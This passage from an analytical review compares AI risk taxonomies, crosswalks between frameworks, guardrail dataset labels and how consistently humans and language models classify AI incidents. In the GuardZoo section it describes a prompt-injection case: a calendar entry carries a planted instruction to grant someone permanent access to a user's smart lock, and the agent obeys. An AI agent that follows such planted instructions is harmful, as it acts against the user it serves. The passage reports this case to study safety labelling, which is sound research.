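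Coding errors are another source of doubt, because one person extracted each framework's risks and the team has not tested how reliable the sorting is. Slattery and colleagues acknowledge that having two people do each step would have reduced the risk of bias or error. They also accept that starting from an existing taxonomy imposes a particular "lens" on the data, and say they tried to limit this by sorting each risk according to its authors' exact wording. That helps when an entry has a clear description, but can't help much when it is only a heading.

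None of these problems makes the main result doubtful. Correcting for broad wording would raise the average above 8 subdomains, but the average would have to triple for the typical framework to cover them all. A framework about catastrophes would still not cover toxic content. The exact percentages are less reliable, particularly for rare subdomains, where classifying two or three entries differently could double the figure.

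### Is a rarely mentioned risk a neglected one?

The share of frameworks that mention a risk shows how widely existing lists cover it, not how much it matters. Slattery and colleagues recorded neither likelihood nor severity, and they don't claim that the share measures importance. They do say that multi-agent risks and AI welfare, which few frameworks mention, deserve more attention, but they argue this from where the technology is heading and from uncertainty about whether AI could be sentient.

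The 74 frameworks are not all independent. Three come from Weidinger and colleagues, and the first two cover the same 13 subdomains. The interim and full versions of the International AI Safety Report are both included, and they share 10 of their 11 subdomains. A risk can therefore gain several mentions because one influential group keeps revising its work. Only two frameworks mention AI welfare, and one is a 2025 taxonomy of systemic risks by Uuk and colleagues, two of whom (Risto Uuk and Peter Slattery) also work on the Repository.

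A document can also mention a risk without saying much about it. *The AI Risk Observatory* (Jaworski and Sutton, 2026) used a language model to classify the annual reports of companies listed in the UK. In 2025, 41.2% of reports mentioned AI as a risk, but only 4.3% gave a substantive account, with a specific mechanism and concrete steps to deal with it. Company reports differ from taxonomies, and companies have legal reasons to mention risks they have barely considered. But the coverage table also counts mentions, so a framework gets the same mark for a single line on privacy as for a chapter.

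### Other ways to build the list

Before the Repository, AIR 2024, by Zeng and colleagues, compiled a common list of 314 types of risk from government regulations and company policies, as Galdon Clavell and colleagues report. The list is far more detailed than most frameworks, yet it covers only 11 of the MIT subdomains, fewer than the 13 that Weidinger and colleagues covered with about 20 types. AIR 2024 is not marked as covering misinformation, environmental harm or AI systems that pursue their own goals. Its sources probably explain these gaps. Company policies often set out what users may not do with a product, so a list drawn from them will cover misuse in detail but say little about what the system might do by itself.

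La Malfa, Meegahapola and colleagues (2026), in *Unaccountable Delegation, Fading Skills*, started from people's jobs instead. They took 2,078 computer-based tasks from an American database of occupations and had a language model generate risks that might arise if an AI agent did each task or helped with it. This produced 8,356 scenarios, and they added 222 real workplace incidents and 11 failures from a study of AI agents. They sorted these using an existing taxonomy of generative AI risks, extended it where scenarios didn't fit, and ended up with 15 categories. They then checked whether ten other classifications had a full match, a partial match or no match for each category.

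| Workplace category | Result across the ten classifications |
|---|---|
| Discriminatory outcomes | Full match in 9 |
| Physical risks | Full match in 7 |
| Psychological and social risks | Full match in 6 |
| Erroneous actions by agents | Full match in 2 |
| Defective outputs | No match in 6 |
| Strategic failures | No full match; absent from 7 |
| Operational failures | No full match; absent from 8 |

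Discrimination is near the top here too, as it is in the MIT results. That is modest evidence that it belongs to a common core, since the two teams built their lists in different ways. (The evidence is modest because the comparisons overlap: AIR 2024 and several other frameworks appear in both, and the Repository is itself one of the ten.)

The gaps that La Malfa and colleagues found are mostly harms to the organisation that uses the AI, such as interrupted work or poor strategy. They conclude, correctly, that existing classifications were not designed for AI agents in workplaces, but this doesn't show that the classifications are deficient. One of the ten, from researchers at Sony, is a taxonomy of harms from speech generators, which nobody would expect to cover a company's strategic failures. The comparison also measures only how much of the 15 categories the others cover, so a classification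 could include dozens of risks missing from the 15 without improving its result.

Generating risks from job tasks also leaves gaps. None of the 8,356 generated scenarios fell under geopolitical and security risks, a category that exists only because La Malfa and colleagues added real incidents. Harms to the functioning of society account for 0.4% of scenarios, which they attribute to having asked about individual tasks. They warn against treating such percentages as estimates of how often the risks occur in real workplaces.

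The two studies disagree about at least one framework that they both examined, a 2025 report on multi-agent risks by Hammond and colleagues. In the MIT table, the report covers only one subdomain, "multi-agent risks". La Malfa and colleagues also found a full match in it for manipulative behaviour by agents, which would fall most naturally under AI goals or dangerous capabilities in the MIT taxonomy. The two teams could both have read the report correctly, because they used different methods. The MIT rule allows one subdomain per entry, and "multi-agent risks" is broad enough to cover every entry in the report, whereas La Malfa and colleagues searched the report separately for each of their categories.

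They also asked 26 workers to sort workplace risks using three taxonomies: their own, the one they had extended, and the MIT domain taxonomy. With each taxonomy, the workers found a suitable category at least 96% of the time. But with the MIT taxonomy, 52% of their choices fell in one domain, "AI system safety, failures, and limitations". A taxonomy can score well on coverage because one of its categories is broad enough to hold almost anything. A company that put half its workplace risks in that category would learn little about which of them needed different safeguards.

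### When is a gap a fault?

Slattery and colleagues describe existing taxonomies as generally partial and suggest that new ones include a broader range of risks. They also hope that the Repository will reduce duplication. These aims conflict, because if all 74 taxonomies covered all 24 subdomains, they would be long and have much the same contents. A specialist taxonomy can cover its subject in more depth. Coghlan and Parker's account of harm to animals covers only 1 of the 24 subdomains, but adding unrelated risks such as fraud would not improve it.

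A gap in a list becomes a fault when people rely on the list for something it leaves out. In the coverage table, the NIST profile has no mark for AI systems that pursue their own goals. That matters little if a company is using the profile to review a tool that writes advertisements, but it matters a lot if the profile is the company's only checklist for an agent with access to its bank account. A list can also develop gaps as AI changes. Galdon Clavell and colleagues note that the major AI regulations predate the use of AI agents, so an omission that was reasonable when legislators drafted the rules may now leave a company exposed. TC260 released a second version of its framework in September 2025, but the coverage table includes only the 2024 version.

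Low overlap may even be an advantage for someone who can use more than one list. Uuk and colleagues' taxonomy of systemic risks covers 18 of the 24 subdomains, and the 2022 Weidinger taxonomy covers the other six, which include toxic content, privacy and fraud. The two share only seven subdomains, fewer than the 9.8 expected by chance, yet together they cover all 24. But both have unusually close ties to the MIT taxonomy they are measured against, which grew out of Weidinger's, and two of the Repository's researchers helped to write Uuk and colleagues'. They might leave gaps if measured against the workplace categories or a list that included animals.

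## Do they draw the lines between categories in the same places?

Taxonomies often draw the lines in different places, even when their categories have the same name. It is hard to say how often, because most people who match categories across taxonomies publish the matches without testing them.

### How a crosswalk is made

To make a crosswalk, someone takes a category from one scheme, reads its definition, and looks in the other scheme for categories that cover the same cases. A careful crosswalk also records whether the two categories are equal, one is a subset of the other, they partly overlap (each includes cases that the other leaves out), or they share no cases.

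All four relations occur in *Lost in Localization* (Chua, Tan and colleagues, 2025). The team built RabakBench, a set of more than 5,000 texts in Singlish, Chinese, Malay and Tamil, and used it to test 13 guardrails, filters that flag harmful text entering or leaving a chatbot. Most of the guardrails had their own categories, so the team matched these to RabakBench's six.

| Guardrail's category | Match in RabakBench | Relation |
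|---|---|---|
| Amazon: "Insults" | Insults | Equal |
| Google: "Sexually Explicit" | Sexual, severe level only | Subset |
| Qwen3Guard: "Unethical Acts" | Insults, and the milder levels of hate and misconduct | Overlaps with hate and misconduct |
| Llama Guard 3: "Privacy" | No match | None |

Chua and colleagues published only the matches, but readers can infer how the categories relate from the levels that were matched. These relations affect how to interpret a test result. For example, RabakBench's milder sexual level includes frank talk about condoms, so anyone who treated Google's category as equal to "sexual" would wrongly count Google's filter as failing when it let such talk through.

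RabakBench's instructions put a slur about someone's sexuality under "insults", because sexuality is not a protected trait in Singapore. Another guardrail might call the same slur hate, and a crosswalk that linked "hate" to "hate" would hide the difference. The closest match Chua and colleagues found for Microsoft's "Hate" category was "Insults or Hate". They admit that some of their matches are imprecise, and mainly report whether each guardrail flagged a text at all. This makes the comparison fairer, but it doesn't show whether the guardrails agree on categories.

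Recording that an entry has no match is also useful. The Secure Controls Framework, a catalogue of security and privacy measures, has a row-by-row mapping to NIST's generative AI profile. One row of the profile, which lists factors such as psychological impacts and possible malicious use, is marked "No relationship". If the row were blank, a reader couldn't tell whether the catalogue had nothing suitable or nobody had checked.

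### What evidence supports the links?

OWASP's *GenAI Security Industry Framework Crosswalk* (2026) maps 51 vulnerabilities from four lists to controls (safeguards or procedures that an organisation can adopt) in 25 frameworks, including MITRE ATLAS and the EU AI Act. That allows up to 1,275 pairings of a vulnerability with a framework, and each can involve several controls. OWASP recommends using the crosswalk to find gaps in coverage, so a wrong link could lead a security team to believe it had dealt with a vulnerability when it hadn't.

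OWASP's announcement gives no evidence that vulnerabilities are matched to the right controls. The documentation for an earlier version, OWASP's *GenAI Security Crosswalk*, describes an automatic check of each file's sections, web links and counts. A file could pass this check even if it matched every vulnerability to the wrong control.

Each file in that version shows which controls in a framework address a given vulnerability, not whether two categories have the same boundary. Limiting an AI agent's access to files, for example, may help against both data leaks and excessive agency, but this doesn't make them the same risk. The crosswalk could therefore be very useful for choosing safeguards and still show little about where one category ends and another begins.

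NIST's *Crosswalk Documents* page lists mappings between its AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide for organisations, and other documents such as international standards and Singapore's AI Verify testing framework. Outside bodies made most of the mappings. NIST staff check that each submission reflects NIST's own framework accurately, but they do not vouch for how it represents the other document. NIST also warns that neither document necessarily covers everything in the other. Mappings can also go out of date. NIST has replaced its January 2023 mapping to a draft of the risk management standard ISO/IEC 23894 with a revised one dated August 2025.

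*Risk Atlas Nexus* (Vejsbjerg, Nair and colleagues, 2026) presents an IBM tool that links nine taxonomies, including MIT's. A user describes a planned product, such as a chatbot that gives medical advice, and a language model suggests which risks apply. If the user selects "confabulation", NIST's term for a model making things up, the tool shows related risks from other taxonomies, along with safeguards and tests. The links follow a common standard for sharing mappings, which makes them easier to reuse but doesn't make them correct. In support of the tool, the paper reports more than 5,700 visits to the online demonstration and positive informal feedback, which show interest in the tool but not whether its links are accurate.

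The Cloud Security Alliance's *Validating LLM Generated Control Mappings Beyond Aggregate Accuracy* recommends a better test, in which experts map a sample of perhaps 20 to 30 controls spanning the categories of both frameworks, and someone then calculates kappa between their mappings and the language model's. The experts' agreement with each other sets the target. If three analysts reach a kappa of only 0.65, it makes no sense to require 0.90 from the model.

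The same test would work for crosswalks made by people, but the recommended sample of 25 links is too small. If two analysts each called about half of the links correct and reached a kappa of 0.65, the 95% interval would run from about 0.35 to 0.95. A sample of that size also couldn't include all 51 of OWASP's vulnerabilities.

### Sorting ATLAS cases with OWASP's categories

Another way to compare two schemes is to sort real cases collected under one into the categories of the other. Ogbanufe and Agrawal (2026), in *Governing AI Threats Through Adversarial Threat Frameworks*, did this with 52 case studies from MITRE ATLAS and the OWASP Top 10. They used directed content analysis, in which researchers start from existing categories and look for them in each case. They found "substantial but uneven alignment", with three kinds of gap.

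Some OWASP categories were underrepresented in the ATLAS cases. This could happen without any disagreement about boundaries, since ATLAS collects attacks and some of OWASP's risks don't need an attacker. For example, Air Canada's chatbot misinformed travellers without anyone attacking it. The case studies are also not a random sample of attacks, so a category that rarely appears in them may still be common elsewhere.

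Other gaps involved vulnerabilities specific to one modality (a type of input or output, such as text, images or sound). For example, fooling a face-recognition system with an altered photograph is an attack on an AI system, but OWASP's list is for language-model applications.

OWASP's categories also didn't cover attackers' preparations, such as researching a target or acquiring tools. This is because OWASP sorts flaws in applications, and an attacker who is still preparing hasn't exploited one yet. A better crosswalk can't fix this, since no OWASP category corresponds to these preparations. A security team that wants to detect attacks early needs ATLAS as well as OWASP's list.

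### Merging the labels of safety datasets

The labelled datasets that developers use to train and test guardrails have the same problem. In *Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets*, Onuoha, Sunu and Sikiru (2026) reviewed 21 resources in Hausa, Swahili and French and found at least ten labelling schemes that were not equivalent. Some only mark a text as offensive or not, while others score it on eight dimensions of toxicity or sort it into twelve kinds of hazard. To compare the schemes, the team mapped them all to six categories of harm, and called this mapping "a documented judgment, not a measurement".

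They match each label by its definition, not its name. If a label spans two categories, they record it under both and flag it. If it fits none, they leave it out of the six categories, as they did with a Swahili test of fraud and information leaks by AI agents. They also keep the original labels so anyone who disagrees can redo the mapping.

Even with good rules like these, details can get lost. Onuoha and colleagues explain that the "offensive" label in one Hausa dataset covers both hate speech and harassment, but their summary table of example labels lists it only under harassment.

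Mo, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails*, combined samples from nine datasets into one, GuardZoo, with 32,460 conversations. They merged equivalent categories, which left 19, and then merged categories that often occurred together, which left 15. But they found that converting the old labels directly introduced "mismatch and noise", so they relabelled everything. Three language models labelled each conversation, and the team accepted the labels only if all three agreed on whether the conversation was unsafe and on every category. The models agreed on 20,133 conversations, and human annotators decided the other 12,327 (38%).

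Models can disagree about a hard case even if its old label was right, so the 38% is not an error rate for the old labels. Some relabelling was also unavoidable because, according to Mo and colleagues, two of the nine datasets, which supplied 7,634 of the conversations, had only "safe" and "unsafe" labels. No crosswalk could have provided the categories for those conversations.

Even with the new categories, 35% of the unsafe conversations belonged in more than one category. In one such conversation, a user asks an AI agent for the details of a doctor's appointment. The calendar entry contains a planted instruction to give somebody permanent access to the user's smart lock, and the agent obeys. The final labels are agent safety, cyberattack and non-violent unethical behaviour. If two datasets each allowed only one label, their annotators could easily choose different labels even if they agreed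 about what happened.

The guardrails' results also suggest that differences in category boundaries were a large part of the problem. One version of Llama Guard 3 correctly judged whether a conversation was safe or unsafe 70% of the time, but scored under 4 out of 100 at naming the categories of the unsafe ones. After training on GuardZoo's labels, its category score rose to 69. It had probably already detected much of the harm but sorted it by a different scheme.

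### What is lost by merging hate speech with discrimination?

Mo and colleagues merged categories that often occurred together, including hate speech and discrimination. The resulting category also includes harassment. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024), by Gipiškis, San Joaquin and colleagues, instead lists hate among harms from content and discrimination among harms to legal rights.

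GuardZoo merges hate speech and discrimination into one category, but a guardrail could detect one and miss the other. A guardrail can detect a request for a post urging attacks on a religious minority partly from its hostile wording, but a polite request for a job advert that will put off women who might become pregnant has none. In GuardZoo, 2,259 unsafe conversations have the merged category as their only label. If 2,000 of them were hate speech and 259 were discrimination, a guardrail that caught all the hate speech and none of the discrimination would still catch 89% of the conversations. Nobody could find that failure from the merged labels, or recover the original split without rereading the conversations.

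The merger spares annotators a difficult distinction, and it does little harm if a company only wants to block both kinds of request. It is a much bigger problem for an employer that wants to know whether a recruitment assistant will help managers discriminate.

Frequent co-occurrence is also a weak reason to merge two categories. In RabakBench, hate speech and physical violence overlapped more than any other pair, but Chua and colleagues kept them separate. Their "discriminatory" label was among the most likely to appear alone. Even this comparison depends on how the labels are defined, because Chua and colleagues use "discriminatory" for derogatory generalisations about a protected group, which Onuoha and colleagues would count as hate speech.

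### Causes and harms in one list

Some categories overlap because a list mixes causes with harms, a criticism Gipiškis and colleagues make of the MIT domain taxonomy. Most of its domains describe a kind of harm or hazard, but one, "AI system safety, failures, and limitations", can also cause the others. If a recruitment tool rejects qualified women because of poor training data, the harm is discrimination and the cause is a system failure. A coder who may choose only one domain has to leave out either the harm or the cause.

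This may help explain why the workers in La Malfa and colleagues' study chose that domain so often, since many harms from AI at work involve a system failure.

Gipiškis and colleagues propose classifying each risk twice, in one taxonomy of harms and another of risk sources. The source taxonomy has several dimensions, including whether the risk was intentional, whether a human or an AI triggered it, and whether the AI was too capable or not capable enough. The recruitment tool would go under "discrimination and bias" in the harm taxonomy, and under "unintentional" and "AI inadequacy" in the source taxonomy. They argue that describing the source makes it easier to choose a remedy, such as better training data for a technical failure or identity checks on customers for deliberate misuse.

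Their own taxonomy is meant to list only harms, but it includes deception, manipulation and criminal activities, which are things people do rather than the damage that results. The election deepfake would fit under both "political usage" and "manipulation". They also concede that a model's false statement could count as an ability to write fiction or an inability to tell the truth. Whether something is a cause or a harm can also depend on how far one traces its effects. A cyberattack harms a hospital by shutting down its computers, and the shutdown in turn harms patients. Separating causes from harms removes one source of overlap but leaves many others.

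### Accident, misuse and structure

Lists that sort only by cause face a different objection. In *Thinking About Risks From AI*, Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) criticise the common division into accidents, in which a system behaves in unintended ways, and misuse, in which people use it unethically. They argue that both categories draw attention to the last step before the harm, and so to remedies such as better engineering or punishing the offender. Earlier steps may offer better opportunities to prevent the harm.

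Zwetsloot and Dafoe's main example is the fatal crash of an Uber self-driving car in 2018. Commentators first blamed the car's vision system, which would make the crash a straightforward technical accident. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough for emergency braking to prevent the crash, but engineers had turned the emergency brake off. They feared that an oversensitive brake would make the car look bad next to competitors' cars, and they were under pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly considering cutting the project. More skilled engineers might have helped, but they would have faced the same pressure. Zwetsloot and Dafoe conclude that prevention also requires changing the incentives, for example through regulation and legal liability.

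Some risks may involve neither an accident nor misuse. Suppose AI let one country track another's nuclear missiles. The second country might fear losing its ability to retaliate, and so be quicker to attack in a crisis, even if every AI system worked as intended. Zwetsloot and Dafoe compare this to railways before the First World War. On one disputed account, interlocking timetables forced governments into rapid, all-or-nothing decisions about mobilising their armies.

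The nuclear example is stronger because the scenario would fit neither category, however thoroughly it was investigated. The Uber crash was still an accident, and investigators can call it one and also ask about commercial pressure, as they evidently did here.

Adding "structural" as a third category would create new boundary problems. A later essay, *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, points out that a category for risks with especially important structural causes would have vague boundaries. Zwetsloot and Dafoe avoid much of this difficulty by proposing a structural perspective to use alongside the other two, so one can ask about incentives whichever category an incident is in.

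Even the meaning of "accident" is disputed. In the comments on *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, an online post, one reader takes its author to mean that harm caused by negligence is not an accident. The AI researcher Rohin Shah replies that people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing. Shah would reserve "structural" for cases in which no particular person or organisation was at fault. By that standard, the Uber crash, Zwetsloot and Dafoe's leading illustration of structural risk, might not be structural.

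### One scheme or several?

One reply to these difficulties is that nobody needs a single correct set of boundaries. A security engineer needs to know which flaw to fix, and a regulator needs to know who was harmed and which duties apply. Someone trying to prevent another Uber crash needs to know about the commercial pressure. A single scheme for all of them would either need a huge number of categories or merge some that one of them needs kept separate. Gipiškis and colleagues see "no obvious best way" to organise a list of risk sources, and care more about whether the list is complete.

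This reply works well when people apply several schemes to the same cases. If a record of the Uber crash includes the harm, the disabled brake and the pressure on the engineers, nobody has to decide which of them is the real category. The reply works less well when each organisation labels its own cases with its own scheme, because any comparison then depends on a mapping between the schemes that probably nobody has tested. Keeping the original labels helps, but it preserves only the distinctions that the original labellers made.

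## Do different people put the same incident in the same category?

Often they don't. In the tests so far, people who label AI incidents separately agree more than they would by chance, but usually not enough to support firm conclusions. Scores range from 0.31 to 1.00 on kappa and similar measures, and much of that spread probably comes from differences in how researchers chose and prepared the labellers. There is especially little evidence for the MIT taxonomies. Slattery and colleagues have not formally tested them on independent users, so the most direct evidence is the MIT AI Incident Tracker's pilot study of ten incidents.

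### Ten incidents and two reviewers

The tracker's results have appeared in *Time* magazine and the 2026 World Disasters Report, so its labels already influence how people see AI risk. In the pilot, published in June 2026, MIT had two reviewers with backgrounds in AI research separately read the original reports of the ten incidents. They followed the same instructions as the tracker's language model and ignored anything else they knew about the incidents. For each incident they chose a domain, a subdomain, an EU AI Act tier and three causal labels. They also rated the severity of ten types of harm, such as financial loss and environmental damage.

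Weighted kappa was 0.56 for the EU tier and 0.31 for severity. The severity score is based on 100 ratings, but these cover only ten incidents, with ten ratings each. The prevalence problem may have lowered the score, since few incidents cause many types of harm and most ratings were probably at the bottom of the scale. Even so, the two experts agreed only weakly on severity despite having the same reports and instructions, and severity is the rating policymakers would most want when deciding which incidents matter.

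### How the language models did

The reviewers then discussed their disagreements and settled on a consensus label for each rating. MIT compared labels from eight language models with this consensus, using the two reviewers' original agreement as a baseline.

All eight models comfortably beat the baseline on the causal taxonomy. Most were close to it on domain, and those that fell short on subdomain missed it by about one incident. The EU tier was much harder, and four models agreed with the consensus less than chance would predict: OpenAI's GPT 5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, and Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview and Gemma 3 27B. Across all the models and instructions tested, 43% of errors put the tier too high and 57% put it too low, so the models weren't simply exaggerating the danger. MIT thinks they had trouble telling the tiers' definitions apart.

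A model can match the human baseline while being less accurate than the reviewers, because MIT compared the reviewers with each other but compared the models with the reviewers' consensus. Suppose each reviewer answers a yes-or-no question correctly 80% of the time, their mistakes are unrelated, and discussion always leads them to the right answer. Two reviewers would agree on 68% of incidents (both right on 64% and both wrong on 4%), but a third, equally accurate reviewer would match the consensus on 80%. A model that was only as accurate as each reviewer would therefore beat the baseline by 12 percentage points.

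To improve the results on the EU tier, MIT had Claude Opus 4.6 read the models' explanations of their labels and propose five clarifications to the instructions. MIT tested each clarification alone and then all five together. With all the clarifications added, Opus 4.6 matched or exceeded the human baseline on all five taxonomies.

But this result came from the same ten incidents that MIT had used to find the problem. Picking the best of several versions on such a small sample can make a model look better than it is. Suppose six sets of instructions would each lead the model to the right tier 70% of the time, with unrelated errors. The chance that at least one of them gets nine or more out of ten right is about 62%. MIT plans to hold back a set of human-reviewed incidents for later checks, which should show how much of the improvement was real.

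According to MIT's *Harm Taxonomy*, a page that presents the tracker's severity ratings, the model now agrees with expert consensus about as well as two experts agree with each other. The article with the evidence has not been published yet. If the experts in that study agree with each other no better than those in the pilot did, matching their level of agreement is a modest achievement. Since the pilot, the tracker has added psychological harm, epistemic harm and child sexual exploitation to its severity scale, so the pilot's 0.31 doesn't cover them.

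### Why some other tests got higher scores

Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, labelled 1,331 reported incidents involving children. They measured how well two coders agreed on a random sample of 150 before the coders discussed their labels. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.73 for the category of harm and 0.67 for the type of failure that led to it. Kappa was 0.58 for a flag marking incidents where it was unclear from the reports whether harm had fully occurred. Jiao and colleagues follow Krippendorff's advice and treat every finding about types of failure as provisional. Both coders were on the team that developed the categories, so people who had only read the definitions might agree less.

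Training can raise agreement much further. *Deepfakes, Phrenology, Surveillance, and More! A Taxonomy of AI Privacy Risks* (2023) reports an average kappa of 0.94 on 65 cases. Before that test, the second coder studied the written definitions, labelled 132 other cases, and discussed every disagreement with the first coder until they agreed. This is a sensible way to prepare two people to label a large collection. The result shows that people can learn the distinctions, but not that a regulator in another country would apply them the same way without such training.

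Bajaj (2026), in *Evaluation Blindness*, sorts failures of AI products into six classes, such as infrastructure failures and safety failures. An engineer at Meta, who saw only the definitions and a description of each incident, gave the same label as Bajaj to all 20 incidents in the test, so Bajaj reports a kappa of 1.00. With a sample that small, true agreement could still be as low as about 84%, or a kappa of about 0.80.

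The engineer also found four of the 20 incidents ambiguous. In two of them, chatbots invented legal advice or citations, so the cause was a model's error but the consequence was legal trouble. Bajaj and the engineer both labelled these two by their consequence. If the engineer had decided all four ambiguous cases the other way, kappa would have been about 0.75. The engineer had also written a paper on failures of AI agents that Bajaj cites. Bajaj discloses this and says the labelling was independent, but two people who work on the same problem are more likely to decide ambiguous cases the same way than two people who don't.

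In *A Collaborative, Human-Centred Taxonomy of AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Harms*, Abercrombie, Benbouzid and colleagues (2024) used agreement mainly to find bad definitions. A group of volunteers developed the taxonomy for the AIAAIC Repository, a public archive of more than 1,500 incidents and controversies. Over nine rounds in early 2024, they made more than 1,000 annotations of 39 incidents. Their software calculated alpha for each incident and drew a diagram of the labels each person had chosen. The group then revised the taxonomy where people had chosen different labels.

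This is a good way to write a taxonomy, but it makes alpha harder to interpret. Abercrombie and colleagues use the average as a performance target and expect it to move towards 1 as the definitions improve. It would also rise if the volunteers grew used to one another's interpretations. Abercrombie and colleagues had not tested the taxonomy on anyone outside the group when they published, and they say it "remains to be seen" how usable it is for people less familiar with it.

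### Where the disagreements come from

Some disagreements arise because the reports leave out important facts. Jiao and colleagues lacked the information to assign a category of individual harm to 112 of their 1,331 incidents. *Scalable AI Incident Classification* (Mylius, 2025) describes an early version of the MIT tracker. Spot checks suggested that its severity ratings differed from a human's by one or two points in roughly 20% of incidents. A few differed by much more, and Mylius traced some of those to sparse or inconsistent reports. Journalists' commentary also caused errors, so the tool rates severity from a structured list of harms instead of the original text.

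A taxonomy can give coders a way to record their uncertainty. As Sidhu and colleagues explain, coders who use the Goals, Methods, and Failures taxonomy mark each label as "known" or "potential", so they don't have to guess or leave a blank. But people can also disagree about how uncertain to be. In the child-incident study, the flag for unconfirmed harm had the lowest agreement score of the three.

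Overlapping definitions cause other disagreements. Jiao and colleagues' coders had particular trouble separating "contextual norms violation" from "governance noncompliance". In one incident, Snap's chatbot discussed age-inappropriate topics with accounts registered to 13-year-olds. Jiao and colleagues classify this as a norms violation, but a coder who believed Snap had also broken a child-protection rule could reasonably choose governance noncompliance.

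These are two of the largest categories in the study, with 398 and 227 incidents, so each count is doubtful. Their combined count is more reliable, because confusing one with the other doesn't change the total. Jiao and colleagues place both in a broader group of failures in how people deploy and oversee AI, which accounts for 779 incidents, or 59%. Their main conclusion, that harm to children more often accompanies these failures than defects in the model, is therefore more reliable than their ranking of individual failures.

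Confusion between the broader groups would be more serious, and allowing only one type of failure per incident makes it more likely. At a school in the Baltimore area, an AI weapons detector mistook a student's bag of chips for a gun, and armed police handcuffed the student. Jiao and colleagues label this a reliability failure, which counts as a technical failure of the model. Yet they call the model's error "ordinary" and attribute the severity to a procedure that didn't require anyone to confirm the threat before armed police responded. Another coder could accept this explanation and label the incident a deployment failure instead.

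A catch-all category can instead hide a disagreement. In the MIT causal taxonomy, "Other" can mean that a human and an AI system caused the harm together, or that the source doesn't make clear who caused it. Slattery and colleagues put 21% of their coded risks in this category. Two coders might both choose "Other" for the school incident, one because the software and the police each played a part, and the other because the news report was vague. They would count as agreeing, although they had understood the incident differently.

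MIT suggests that future studies could score how relevant each category is to an incident instead of choosing one. Abercrombie and colleagues already let annotators list several harms. Either approach would suit the school incident better than a single label, but coders would have to agree on how many labels to use or how high to set each score.

The people doing the labelling also differ. MIT lists the reviewers' levels of experience among the likely reasons for their disagreements. *LITMUS* (2026) describes a system that uses MIT's categories to draft summaries of the risks of planned AI uses. The people who checked its output did not fully agree. The paper links this to earlier findings that people anticipate different harms depending on their perspectives and social positions. Training might make such raters agree, but it could do so by teaching them the trainer's view of which harms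 are serious. That would be a loss if the raters who disagreed knew more about the people affected.

### Clearer instructions help, up to a point

An older experiment at CSET, reported in *Classifying AI Systems* (Aiken, 2021), tested how much the design of a scheme affects agreement. Aiken recruited 361 people in the United States through an online marketplace for small tasks. They used one of four frameworks to classify short descriptions of AI systems, such as a missile defence system and a program that plays the board game Go. Because they classified systems rather than incidents, the results apply only indirectly to incident databases. But few studies have compared several schemes in this way, and this one collected 1,831 classifications.

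Aiken tested one framework with and without a rubric, a table that summarised what each combination of labels meant. People classified systems significantly better with the rubric. Without it, they matched the experts' labels only 43% of the time on average. The framework was the same in both cases, so this is fairly strong evidence that the rubric helped.

The wording of the labels seems to matter too. Three of the frameworks covered only a system's impact and its autonomy (how much it can do without a person). The most successful of the three described autonomy by whether the system acts, makes a decision for a person to carry out, or flags information for a person to evaluate. The other two used general terms such as "high", "medium" and "low", or "significant", "some" and "minimal". The descriptive labels may not fully explain the difference, since the least successful framework also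 had longer definitions and an extra level.

Even with the best of these frameworks, people still had trouble classifying systems' autonomy. Aiken counted a label as consistent if at least 65% of people chose it. By that standard, people consistently and accurately classified the impact of five of the eight systems, but the autonomy of only two. They also did worse when a description didn't mention a specific use. An incident database could probably improve agreement by giving coders a one-page rubric and replacing vague severity levels with descriptions of what happened, but coders would still lack any facts missing from a report.

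People can also agree on an answer that experts consider wrong. Using a fourth, longer framework, 76% of people rated the autonomy of a program for predicting drug interactions as medium, while the experts rated it low. Aiken warns that the experts sometimes disagreed among themselves, so their labels aren't a perfect standard.

### Is a model that gives stable labels reliable?

A language model that labels incidents consistently isn't necessarily a reliable substitute for human coders. MIT ran each model three times on the same incidents. Claude Opus 4.6 was the most consistent, averaging 94%, and Claude Haiku 4.5 was the least, averaging 69%. Yet Haiku 4.5 was one of the three models that most clearly beat the human baseline on severity.

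Repeating a classification removes some errors. *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (2025) describes a study that had a model classify each incident three times and kept the categories that appeared at least twice. If a model answers a yes-or-no question wrong 20% of the time, at random, a majority vote of three reduces the error rate to about 10%. But if the model misapplies a definition, it will probably make the same mistake all three times, and the vote won't correct the error.

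Using several models is a better check, since they may not share the same misunderstanding. *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* (2026) treats disagreement among three models as a sign that an incident is ambiguous. But models are often trained on similar text, so they can share mistakes. *Iterative Audit Convergence in LLM-Managed Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports a kappa of 0.80 between its author's labels for 18 software defects and those of a panel of four models. The author acknowledges that this doesn't replace a test with a second human coder.

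*A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) compared a model with each human rater separately, which avoids the uneven baseline in the MIT pilot. It used two narrow topics, injuries involving autonomous vehicles and harms involving AI chatbots. Three people rated incidents for the first topic and four for the second. The raters and the model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, decided whether each incident involved the relevant people or systems (the subject) and the relevant harm (the event). A full match required both. The table shows the average kappas.

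| Topic and decision | Between people | Between the model and people |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicles: subject | 0.67 | 0.77 |
| Vehicles: event | 0.80 | 0.51 |
| Vehicles: full match | 0.56 | 0.69 |
| Chatbots: subject | 0.51 | 0.41 |
| Chatbots: event | 0.87 | 0.83 |
| Chatbots: full match | 0.68 | 0.81 |

On full matches, the model agreed with people more than people agreed with each other. But it did much worse than people at recognising the relevant event in the vehicle cases. This may be because Mengesha and colleagues told the model to answer "indeterminate" instead of "false" when in doubt. Neither answer counts as a full match, so confusing the two would lower the score for the event without affecting the final decision.

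The model also agreed perfectly with one person on full matches for chatbots, but Mengesha and colleagues suspect that this rater may have seen the model's labels. If the average of 0.81 includes that pair, the other three pairs average about 0.75, which is still above the human figure. Mengesha and colleagues call the exercise a sanity check because it involved so few raters and only one run of one model.

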